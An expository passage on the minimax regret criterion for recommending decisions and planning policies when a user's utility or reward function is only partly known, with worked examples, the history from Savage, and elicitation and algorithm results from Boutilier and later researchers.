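Suppose the website has three cars left and U contains only two functions. Under u₁ the customer needs room for luggage, and under u₂ she wants something easy to park. The numbers are what each car is worth to her in pounds, minus the hire charge, so both functions are on the same scale.

| | Value under u₁ | Value under u₂ | Worst value | Regret under u₁ | Regret under u₂ | Largest regret |
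|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (van) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B (estate car) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C (hatchback) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The regret of a decision d under a utility function u is the value it loses compared with the best decision under the same function:

R(d, u) = max EU_u(d′) − EU_u(d), over all decisions d′

The maximum regret of d is its largest regret under any function in the feasible set, and the minimax regret of the whole problem is the smallest maximum regret that any decision achieves:

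MR(d, U) = max R(d, u), over all u in U

MMR(U) = min MR(d, U), over all decisions d

It is often easier to compare two decisions at a time. The pairwise maximum regret of d against a rival d′ is

PMR(d, d′, U) = max [EU_u(d′) − EU_u(d)], over all u in U

and the maximum regret of d is the largest of these figures over all rivals. The estate car could lose £2 to the van and £1 to the hatchback, so its maximum regret is £2. This is the lowest of the three, and minimax regret selects the estate car.

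Maximin selects the hatchback, whose worst value is £4. The hatchback is worth £1 more to the customer than the estate car if she cares about parking, and £4 less if she cares about luggage. A program with a prior might choose the van. If u₁ has a probability of 0.9, the van's expected utility is 9, against 7.5 for the estate car and 4 for the hatchback.

Minimax regret would select the estate car even if u₁ had a probability of 0.99, because it ignores how likely each function is. If the probability is 0.9, the estate car's expected loss is £1.90 and the van's is only £0.40. But no customer loses more than £2 with the estate car, while one in ten would lose £4 with the van. The estate car's expected loss therefore can't exceed £2 under any prior.

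A stranger problem is that adding an option can change which of the existing options the rule selects. Suppose the website adds a fourth car, a two-seater D worth nothing under u₁ and £10 under u₂. This raises the best value under u₂ from £4 to £10. The largest regrets become £10 for the van, £7 for the estate car, £6 for the hatchback and £10 for the two-seater, so the rule switches from the estate car to the hatchback, even though there is no new information about the customer. Maximising expected utility can't cause this switch, because the averages for the estate car and the hatchback don't depend on what else is available. A company could exploit the effect by listing cars that nobody will be advised to take, to steer customers towards another one.

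### A rule of thumb from statistics

The rule comes from statistics, where the unknown is usually the state of the world. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the act with the smallest worst-case loss. He defined loss as negative income, which makes his rule a form of maximin. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) argued for measuring loss against the best act available in the same state instead. He avoided calling this "regret" because he thought the word too emotional.

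In Savage's example, a person has a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 in either case. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the right result nine times in ten. Following the test has an expected payoff of −1.9 if the ladder is defective, which is worse than the −1 from always replacing it, so under maximin the person ignores the test and replaces the ladder. Under minimax regret the person uses the test, because always replacing the ladder gives 2 less than the best act if the ladder is sound, while following the test has an expected regret of 0.9 if it is defective and 0.2 if it is sound.

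Savage did not endorse his own version either. He wrote that a categorical defence was "definitely out of the question", and gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Wrongly accepting the bet and wrongly refusing it lose the same amount, so the rule recommends tossing a coin. Savage expected his readers to see betting against obsolescence as a sound investment. (He allowed people to choose at random, which can lower the largest expected regret. In the example with three cars, taking the van one time in five and the estate car otherwise would reduce it from £2 to £1.60. The later work on unknown utilities recommends a single option.)

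Savage also discussed the problem with the two-seater, which the statistician Herman Chernoff had raised in general form. He compared it to a customer switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. He thought this absurd if the rule was supposed to identify the best act, but replied that nobody he knew claimed that it did. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where people couldn't say what was best. In his 1971 preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

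Savage did find the rule acceptable in one kind of situation, where the largest possible loss is small compared with what the alternatives risk. Someone may vaguely feel that another act is better on average but still be content with one that can't lose much. He thought such situations were common because observations that take little effort can often reduce the possible loss. When the unknown is a person's utility function, a program can make such observations by asking her questions.

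Researchers began to use minimax regret for unknown utilities around 2001. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013), a 2001 conference paper, represented a utility function as a network of attributes in which each attribute outweighs those that depend on it. This structure puts linear constraints on the unknown utilities before the user has given any numbers. *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2001) let decision makers give imprecise ratios between preferences and stop with a recommendation once they accepted that another option might be better. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) cites both papers as early examples of this use.

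Boutilier and colleagues knew the objections and replied that a good prior is often unavailable. One that covers a wide range of users is hard to construct, and calculating with it usually requires approximations that weaken the theoretical case for using it. Upper and lower limits on utilities are easier to obtain and update. They also thought a recommendation that does well on average is little comfort to a user for whom it turns out badly. In procurement, where companies use such programs to choose between suppliers' bids, clients had objected to savings that were only probable and wanted a guarantee that further questions could not have saved them much more.

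A prior is even harder to justify when several people have to guess each other's preferences. The standard theory of such games assumes that all players share one prior over everybody's utility functions. In the 2004 conference paper *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) dropped this assumption and had each player minimise their largest possible regret across the utility functions the others might have. They proved that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if players may randomise their choices.

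### Choosing questions by their effect on regret

Boutilier and colleagues also replied that a few well-chosen questions can make the largest possible loss very small. This would also weaken Chernoff's objection. Suppose the recommended car has a maximum regret of £1 after the website adds a two-seater. That car is then within £1 of the best one, whatever the customer's true utility function is, so a switch caused by the two-seater can cost her at most £1.

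In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier worked out how to choose such questions. Expected utility is a linear function of the unknown utilities, so if the user's answers put linear limits on them, a linear program can find the pairwise maximum regret of any two decisions. With 81 decisions, there are 6,480 ordered pairs to check. Bound queries make this simpler because each answer limits the utility of just one outcome. To find the most utility that choosing d over d′ could lose, the program sets each outcome's utility to its upper limit if d′ is more likely than d to lead to it, and to its lower limit if d is more likely to.

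Take the patient who can have a safe treatment with a utility of 0.6 or a second treatment whose utility may be anywhere from 0 to 1. The safe treatment could lose 0.4 and the second could lose 0.6, so the program recommends the safe one, with a maximum regret of 0.4. It can ask whether the second treatment's utility is above some split point:

| Is the utility above … | Minimax regret after a yes | After a no |
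|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Wang and Boutilier proved that as the split point rises, regret after a yes never goes up and regret after a no never goes down. They also proved that both regrets consist of straight segments when plotted against the split point. The program can therefore find the best of infinitely many questions exactly by examining a limited number of segments for each outcome.

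The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it needs a criterion for the "best" question. Wang and Boutilier compared three. The first, maximin improvement, scores a question by its less helpful answer. In the example it selects the question about 0.6, which removes all regret whatever the answer. But suppose we add a third treatment whose utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1. After a no about the second treatment, the safe treatment's maximum regret is still 0.4, because the third might be worth 1. Every question now has an answer that doesn't help, so the program stops immediately, even though two questions about 0.6 could rule out both alternatives.

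If the program instead averages the improvements after a yes and a no, it can ask the same question forever. In the new example, the question with the highest average is whether the second treatment's utility is above 1. A yes would remove all regret but is impossible, so the program would keep asking. Maximum expected improvement avoids this by weighting the improvement after each answer by that answer's probability, which the program calculates as if every utility within the limits were equally likely. In the example, it asks whether the utility is above 0.8. The patient says yes with probability 0.2, and a yes reduces the largest possible loss from 0.4 to 0.2. Wang and Boutilier proved that as long as minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement.

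They tested the three rules on a smaller version of Boutilier's auction problem, with three goods, 27 possible combinations of bids and 40 simulated users. Maximin improvement stalled after at most five questions, when the average guarantee was still 0.8 and the average true loss was 0.3. The unweighted average lowered the guarantee to 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than asking at random. Expected improvement lowered it below 0.1 within 20 questions and to 0.04 within 40.

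With expected improvement, the true loss was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20, so the recommendations were usually much better than the program could guarantee. But a program that stops only when it can guarantee a loss below 0.1 would ask roughly four times as many questions as the average user needed to get advice that good.

The third rule does use a prior, but only to choose questions, so a poor prior can make the interview longer but doesn't affect the guarantee. In a second problem, the program had to pick one of 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, considering delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the chance of losing the room. When the simulated users had similar utilities and the program had a rough prior that reflected this, the true loss reached zero within four questions in every trial. Regret also fell very quickly when the program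 wrongly assumed that all utilities were equally likely.

### Searching billions of configurations

Checking every pair of decisions is practical for 20 flights but not for the car-hire problem of Boutilier and colleagues. That problem has 26 attributes, including size, manufacturer and safety features, which give almost 62 billion possible configurations and nearly 4 × 10²¹ pairs.

They assumed that the customer's utility is a sum of subutilities over small, overlapping groups of attributes (generalized additive independence). This left 435 unknown numbers, each with an upper and a lower limit. The pairwise maximum regret of two cars is then also a sum. For each group in which the cars differ, the program subtracts the recommended car's lower limit from its rival's upper limit. A group in which they match adds nothing, however uncertain its value, because that value is the same for both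 cars.

To avoid comparing all the cars, the program keeps a short list of rivals and adds to it only when necessary, a technique known as constraint generation. It works as follows with the van, estate car, hatchback and two-seater:

1. The list starts with an arbitrary rival, say the van. Against the van alone, the safest recommendation is the van itself, with a regret of 0.
2. The program looks for the rival that could make this recommendation look worst. It finds the two-seater, which could be worth £10 more, and adds it to the list.
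3. Against the van and the two-seater, the safest recommendation is the hatchback, with a maximum regret of £6.
4. No car could be worth over £6 more than the hatchback, so the program stops.

The true minimax regret lies between the minimax regret against the short list and the current recommendation's maximum regret against all rivals. The first is a lower limit because adding rivals can't reduce regret. After the second step, the limits are £0 and £10, and after the fourth, both are £6. If the customer is waiting, the program can stop early and report both limits.

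In the full problem, a standard integer programming solver carries out these searches without listing the cars. The program found the minimax-regret car in 15 seconds, using 63 rivals out of 62 billion. A house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations took 0.48 seconds and seven rivals. The method is not guaranteed to finish before it has gone through every rival, and in random problems the time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. But even with 30 attributes, it needed only 47 rivals on average, out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶. It also gets faster during an interview, because tighter limits leave fewer serious rivals and the program can reuse the list of rivals from the previous question.

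The program needs numerical utilities even though these cars involve no uncertainty and a plain ranking would identify the best one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a ranking doesn't include how much worse the second-best car is, and without that the program can't determine whether another question is worth asking.

### Questions about the recommendation and its rival

The simplest way to choose questions is to ask whether the subutility with the widest range is above the midpoint of that range. After as many questions as there are unknown subutilities, the widest remaining range is guaranteed to be at most half what it was. With 150 unknowns, however, it may take 150 questions to halve the limit on regret, and many of them would be about combinations that no available car has.

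Under the current-solution strategy, the system instead considers only the recommended car and the rival that could beat it by the most. It picks whichever of the two cars' subutilities has the widest limits and asks the user about the midpoint. An answer that raises a lower limit for the recommended car, or reduces an upper limit for the rival, directly reduces the possible loss. The opposite answer may not reduce it, but can show that the rival is a better recommendation.

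A program could also ask the customer to compare the recommended car directly with its strongest rival. With the original three cars, these are the estate car and the van. If she prefers the van, u₁ is right, and the program should recommend the van. If she prefers the estate car, u₂ is right, and the program should recommend the hatchback, which was not in the comparison. Either answer reduces regret to zero. Boutilier and colleagues expected such comparisons to work well in larger problems, but their experiments used only bound queries.

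They ran 45 simulated interviews for each problem. The table gives minimax regret as a percentage of the highest possible utility.

| | Hire cars | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at the start | 18% | 40% |
| Regret with the current-solution strategy | under 2% after 80 questions | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Computing time per question | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

Limiting the computation to five seconds per question barely changed the results. A faster strategy took a tenth of a second and did nearly as well. It uses questions about the car with the highest possible utility and the car with the highest guaranteed utility, which avoids calculating minimax regret for each question. On problems small enough to test every possible midpoint question, both strategies reduced regret almost as fast as always asking the best one. The strategy of halving the widest range did much worse.

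Eighty questions are still far too many for hiring a car. Boutilier and colleagues chose large problems to test the limits of the computation, and considered 160 questions reasonable only where a lot is at stake. Their questions also had a theoretical weakness, because a subutility has no meaning on its own. A question about one part of a car may therefore not have a definite answer unless the scale is obvious, as it is with money.

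In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier dealt with this by fixing the attributes that link one group to the others. For example, the program might ask about engine and size, assuming the car is otherwise a standard model. In a different version of the car-hire problem, with 378 unknown numbers, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Most of the reduction came from simple comparisons between parts of a car, which were very effective for the first ten or so questions. The program also had to ask harder questions about whole cars to reduce regret to zero.

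### One wrong answer

The simulated users in all these experiments answered every question correctly. Real users make mistakes, and a single mistake can remove the true utility function from the feasible set, just as it could mislead the prenatal program. The guaranteed limit on the loss may then no longer hold.

Long interviews make such mistakes likely. If 3 percent of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a customer answers 80 questions correctly is 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9 percent. The other 91 percent would receive a guarantee based on at least one false statement. Many of these errors would do little harm, because people tend to make them when the two choices are almost equally good, but the program cannot distinguish them from serious ones.

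The way the program chooses questions makes errors harder to notice. Boutilier and colleagues mention that their strategies never ask a question that the user could answer inconsistently. Each bound query falls inside the current limits, so either answer fits her earlier ones. The redundant questions that Chajewska and Koller recommended could produce a contradiction, which would be a useful warning of an error. These strategies never ask such questions, because a question whose answer already follows from the current limits can't reduce the calculated regret.

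Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a customer who finds two choices nearly equal could answer "I don't know", which the program would take to mean that their utilities are close. This would prevent some errors in such close comparisons, but not misunderstandings. A program with a prior can allow for wrong answers by using error probabilities, but minimax regret has no direct equivalent because a utility function is either in the feasible set or not. Keeping every function that contradicts at most one or two answers would be safer, but the guarantee would improve more slowly and the customer would have to answer more questions.

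## Planning when the reward function is only partly known

A program that prompts someone through washing their hands has to make a decision at every step, whereas hiring a car takes only one. The program needs a reward for every action in every state, so even a small problem with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards to find out. Regan and Boutilier (2012) extended minimax regret to such problems in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2009 conference paper that went online later.

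An imprecise-reward MDP has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but a feasible set of reward functions instead of a single one. The constraints on this set may come from an expert, a user's answers or observed behaviour. The methods below assume linear constraints, such as "this reward is between 0.4 and 0.6" or "this reward is at least as high as that one".

### Separating what a policy does from what it is worth

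To compare policies under many possible reward functions, Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by its occupancy frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the total discounted probability with which the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the rewards:

V = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a) = r·f

The frequencies don't depend on the rewards, so a program can calculate them once and use them with any reward function. They satisfy one equation for each state s′:

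Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a)

Here β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a that might lead to s′. Any non-negative numbers f(s, a) that satisfy these equations correspond to a policy, which may choose randomly between actions. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f over all actions in s. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing numbers under linear constraints, as in linear programming.

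If g stands for the frequencies of a rival policy, the minimax regret of the problem is

MMR = min max (r·g − r·f)

with the minimum over all policies f, and the maximum over all rivals g and all feasible reward functions r.

A simple example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action's reward is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second's is between 0 and 1. For any policy, the discounted frequencies of the two actions add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

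| Policy | Frequencies | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10 and 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Always the second action | 0 and 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Each action half the time | 5 and 5 | 2 | 3 |

Maximin selects the first policy, which earns at least 4. But if the first reward is 0.4 and the second is 1, this policy earns 4 when 10 was possible. Mixing the actions equally halves the largest regret, because the program takes the worse action only half the time, whichever one that is. The program doesn't need to choose at random. If it alternates between the actions, starting with the first, the frequencies are 5.26 and 4.74 and the maximum regret is 3.16.

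Asking a single question lowers the maximum regret much more than hedging does. Suppose the program asks whether the second reward is at least 0.5. After a yes, the second action could be better than the first by up to 0.6 per step or worse by up to 0.1. If the program takes the second action with probability p, the regret could be as high as 6(1 − p) if that action is better and p if it is worse. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at p = 6/7, so it falls from 3 to 6/7, or about 0.86. After a no, the program takes the first action with probability 6/7, and the maximum regret is again 6/7.

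### Planning for the worst case or for a likely one

Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs used maximin, and most of its algorithms were for uncertain transition probabilities. Maximin is simple when each reward has its own interval, because every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower limits. The program can therefore solve an ordinary MDP with the lower limits and ignore the upper ones. In the example, it would take the first action every time, even if the second action's reward could be as high as 100.

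The calculation is harder when the constraints link different rewards. Suppose the user has said only that the two rewards add up to 1 and that neither is negative. The worst case for one action is then the best case for the other. In 2003, Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published a method for such problems that builds up a list of policies and reward functions. If the policy is always to take the first action, the worst rewards are 0 for that action and 1 for the second. The best policy for those rewards is always to take the second action, and the worst rewards for that policy are 1 and 0. When both reward functions are on the list, the best policy mixes the actions equally and earns 5 under either. No other feasible rewards can lower this, so the method stops.

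McMahan, Gordon and Blum considered costs that an adversary controls. Planning for the worst case (maximin) makes sense against a real opponent, but a user whose rewards are unknown isn't trying to make the program fail. Regan and Boutilier object that maximin policies are too conservative.

For programs that have a prior, Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed criteria between the optimistic and the pessimistic view in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*. The program chooses a probability, say 90 percent, and looks for the policy with the highest value that it will reach or exceed with that probability.

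Suppose all rewards within the two original intervals are equally likely. With a probability of 90 percent, always taking the first action earns at least 4.2, while always taking the second earns at least 1. If a probability of 40 percent is enough, the second action is better, because it earns at least 6 and the first at least 5.2. The choice of action therefore depends on the required probability, which somebody has to pick, much as somebody had to pick the threshold on expected loss in the prenatal program. Some versions of the percentile problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable, depending on the form of the uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier point out that the percentile criterion doesn't average over the whole prior or limit the possible loss.

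### Two problems solved in turn

Programs usually solve MDPs by dynamic programming, which works out the best action one stage at a time. This fails for minimax regret because it would let the adversary set new rewards at every stage. Against the policy that takes the two actions in turn, the adversary could set the second reward to 1 whenever the program takes the first action and to 0 whenever it takes the second. The program would then lose 0.6 at every step, or 6 in total. That is as bad as always taking the first action, so the calculation would show no benefit from alternating. But the user has only one reward function, and when the rewards stay the same throughout, the policy loses at most 3.16.

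Regan and Boutilier keep the rewards fixed by using constraint generation, the technique that found the best hire car without comparing every pair. They alternate between two calculations. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest regret against a short list of reward functions, each with its own best policy. The adversary's problem then looks for the reward function, out of the whole feasible set, that makes this policy look worst, and adds it to the list. In the one-state example the steps are:

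1. The program starts with an arbitrary policy, say always the first action. The adversary's worst rewards are 0.4 and 1, with a regret of 6.
2. Against these rewards alone, the best policy is always the second action, with a regret of 0. The adversary's worst rewards for it are 0.6 and 0, again with a regret of 6.
3. Against both reward functions, the best policy mixes the actions equally, with a regret of 3. The adversary can't find anything worse, so the program stops.

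The master problem is a linear program only slightly larger than the one for an ordinary MDP. The adversary's problem takes nearly all the computing time because it requires choosing rewards and a rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each state-action pair, which was practical only for small MDPs. They also tried a faster approximation that lets these variables take fractional values. Its average error in minimax regret was well below 10 percent. However, it can miss the worst reward function, so the reported regret may be too low, and a program that relies on it could stop asking questions too early.

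The slowness is partly inherent in the problem. In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. By contrast, an MDP with known rewards can be solved in polynomial time. Xu and Mannor also gave algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions.

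The difficulty comes from the number of corners in the feasible set. The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of the rewards, so it is largest at a corner. In the one-state example, the feasible set is a rectangle, and the master problem could include all four corners from the start and solve the problem in one step. With 50 separate intervals, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

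Regan and Boutilier adapted two rules for choosing questions from the car-hire problem. Both use bound queries about the midpoint of one reward's interval. The widest-interval rule is unchanged. The current-solution rule now multiplies each interval's width by the larger of the state-action pair's occupancy frequencies under the recommended policy and the adversary's rival policy, so it never selects a question about an action that neither policy takes.

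They tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The recommended policy was close to the best one after fewer than 50 questions, but the program needed the remaining questions to prove it.

The current-solution rule left the intervals at 67.8 percent of their original total width. The widest-interval rule narrowed them to 15.6 percent, but regret fell more slowly. The current-solution rule generated no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

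Regan and Boutilier also ran both rules with maximin policies instead of minimax-regret policies. Minimax regret with the current-solution rule gave better results even when they judged policies by their worst-case value, except during the first few questions. The one-state example suggests why. The maximin policy has frequencies of 10 and 0, so the current-solution rule gives the first interval a weight of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the second a weight of 0. The program asks whether the first reward is above 0.5, and either answer lowers the minimax regret only from 3 to 2.73. It would keep asking about the first reward and never determine whether the second action is better.

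The other test was about allocating computing resources. Two servers share three units of capacity, and demand on each varies among three levels. This gives 90 states, ten actions and 900 state-action pairs. The "users" are the servers, which must run intensive optimisation and simulation to work out the utility of an allocation, so the burden of answering questions is computational, unlike in a clinic. Minimax regret was almost zero after 200 questions. These had covered about 106.5 different pairs on average, or 12 percent of the total, while the maximin version with the same rule covered just over 68 percent.

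Even 200 questions may be more than this problem needs, because each server's utility depends only on its own demand and capacity. With three levels of demand and zero to three units of capacity, the two servers have 24 utilities in total, apart from the costs of moving capacity. But the experiment gave each of the 900 pairs its own interval. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier developed planning algorithms and rules for choosing questions when rewards are sums of separate parts, and tested them on the same kind of allocation problem and on assistive technology.

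Leaving two-thirds of the uncertainty in place spares the user some questions, but the answers may be of little use for a different problem. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that, in general, a small minimax regret over one set of available policies doesn't guarantee a small regret over another, whereas a close estimate of the user's utility function would serve for both. If the servers got a new unit of capacity, some of the rewards nobody had asked about could become important, and the user would have to answer more questions. The paper also notes that minimax regret limits the loss once the answers are in, but doesn't limit in advance how many questions it will take.

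People may also misunderstand questions about rewards, calling a state good because good things follow from it. Suppose picking up the soap has no reward of its own but leads at the next step to clean hands, which are worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long-term value of picking up the soap is 9. If a caregiver gives 9 as its reward, the program will count the clean hands twice. Regan and Boutilier recognised this problem but did not solve it. They suggested asking people to compare whole sequences of events, perhaps summarised by how often the relevant events occur. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini have a tutor compare sequences of rewards while the program is still planning.

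### Policies that are best for some reward function

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds up the computation of minimax regret by narrowing the set of policies the adversary has to consider. The adversary picks a reward function, and the best policy for it, to maximize the regret of the recommended policy. It therefore needs only nondominated policies, those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Given a list of these policies, the slow mixed-integer program can be replaced with one small linear program per policy. Each linear program finds the rewards that give its policy the greatest advantage over the recommended one.

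Suppose the only unknown is a number w between 0 and 1, which says how much the user cares about speed. Four policies are available:

| Policy | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10w | w is at least 0.6 |
| Careful | 10(1 − w) | w is at most 0.4 |
| Balanced | 6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Slapdash | 4 | never |

The first three policies are nondominated, and the adversary can ignore the fourth. The balanced policy has the smallest maximum regret, 4, which it reaches when w is 0 or 1.

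Their algorithm for finding these policies, πWitness, borrows from a method for POMDPs, where a policy's value is a linear function of the belief just as it is a linear function of the rewards here. It starts its list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list, it tries every small change, which means taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A linear program checks whether some feasible reward function makes the changed policy better than everything on the list. If so, the algorithm finds the best policy for that reward function and adds it. Regan and Boutilier proved that as long as any useful policy is missing, some small change will pass this test, so the list is complete when none does.

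The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the number of nondominated policies can itself be enormous. It depends mostly on the dimension of the reward function, meaning the number of separate unknowns in it. With two unknowns, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. In a second experiment, they kept 64 states and added unknowns:

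| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Even with two actions, 64 states allow 2⁶⁴ deterministic policies, so 6,116 is a tiny share. But the trend is discouraging for problems where every state-action pair has its own unknown reward. The numbers also varied widely between problems of the same size, with a standard deviation of 5,514 at dimension 8.

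A program doesn't need the whole list. If the best policy on a partial list is never more than ε worse than the best policy overall, the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the recommended policy's maximum regret exceeds the true minimum by at most 2ε. In the table of four policies, omitting the balanced one from the adversary's list gives an ε of 1, because at w = 0.5 the balanced policy is worth 6 and the others at most 5. The omission doesn't change the recommendation, because the adversary's strongest rivals are the fast and careful policies. The program may still recommend a policy that isn't on the adversary's list. In random problems with 256 states and six unknowns, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2 percent. Finding them took almost two hours, but the program can do this before it interacts with the user. After that, each calculation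 took less than 0.4 seconds.

πWitness doesn't report how large ε is. Regan and Boutilier solved this in their 2011 paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, with another method from the POMDP literature. The method divides the feasible set into regions according to which policy on the list is best, then checks the corners of the regions, because the error is always largest at one of them. With only the fast and careful policies on the list, the regions meet at w = 0.5. The best policy there is the balanced one, which is better than the other two by 1, so the algorithm adds it to the list. The new corners are at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, where the error is zero, so the list is complete.

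The program also updates its list of policies during the interview. Each answer shrinks the feasible set of reward functions, so some policies are no longer best for any that remain. The program drops these and uses the space for new ones while it waits for the next answer.

They tested this on a version of COACH, the system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks, using a task with 14 steps. At each moment the program could wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. Twelve numbers in the reward function were unknown, including the penalty for each kind of prompt. The program started with fewer than 5 percent of the nondominated policies so that each calculation would take at most a second. It had ten seconds between questions to update this set of policies.

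| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reduce the limit on regret to 20% of its initial value | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stuck at roughly 18% after about 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

Sixty questions is about five for each unknown number, and the calculation was fast enough for a live interview. The paper assumes that a caregiver would answer the questions, although the person washing their hands has to put up with the prompts. Other researchers kept working on the computation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), for example, builds on πWitness but replaces its linear programs with conditions on the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

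### Newer methods for uncertain rewards

Exact methods can now handle much larger problems if the uncertainty is limited to a short list of possible MDPs. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of MDPs that share states and actions but may differ in rewards and transition probabilities. Its algorithm, KAPS, searches through policies by fixing or forbidding one action at a time. For each partial policy, it calculates the best value still possible in each MDP separately. If even that value leaves too much regret in one of the MDPs, KAPS can discard every policy that completes the partial one.

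With five minutes per problem on a laptop, KAPS found the best policy and proved it was the best in nine of 13 test problems. An exact method from 2013 did so in three. One of the problems was about maintaining a machine when only the costs of labour and materials were uncertain. It had 501 states and 18 possible combinations of costs, and KAPS solved it in nine seconds. The older method found an equally good policy, but after five minutes it couldn't rule out one with 98 percent less regret.

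If the MDPs on a list differ only in their rewards, a single policy's maximum regret over the list is also an upper bound on its regret for every weighted average of the listed reward functions, because regret is convex in the rewards. With two uncertain costs, a list of the four combinations of their lowest and highest values therefore bounds the regret for all values in between. With 50 unknown rewards, this again requires 2⁵⁰ entries, so a short list helps only when few rewards are uncertain.

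KAPS also considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. In the one-state example, this restriction raises the minimax regret from 3 to 6. The loss may be small in practice, since Lutz and colleagues designed the algorithm to prepare several policies and choose among them once the true MDP is known. Two policies are enough to remove all regret in the one-state example. In their tests, the second policy always brought the largest improvement, and in two problems it reduced regret to zero. This approach could suit a hospital that must approve its treatment protocols in advance but can ask each patient a few questions before choosing one.

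Uncertain transition probabilities create a different difficulty from uncertain rewards. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that when a policy can return to the same uncertain transition, the largest gap between two policies may not be at a corner of the set of possible probabilities. In one of their examples, the gap is greatest when the unknown probability is 4 − 2√3, about 0.54, and zero at both ends of the range, so a program that checked only the ends would find no difference between the policies.

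In other recent work, the reward is known and the situation varies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that always runs to that corner does very well on average but has large regret in the few mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so a training method that seeks out high-regret mazes gives it more practice on those. Such methods were more reliable than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced mice that ignored the cheese. They also need a correct reward signal in the unusual mazes, and an imprecise-reward MDP lacks such a signal.

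Researchers who learn rewards from human feedback have returned to the feasible set. Feedback often leaves several reward functions equally plausible, so Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose whatever performs best under the worst of these. They also give an algorithm with guarantees for judging which of two policies a person would prefer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that this kind of approach fails if the feasible set is unbounded. In the one-state example, if the second reward could be any number, every policy would have infinite maximum regret, and the rule couldn't distinguish between them. Observed behaviour alone rarely bounds the feasible set, so somebody has to add limits.

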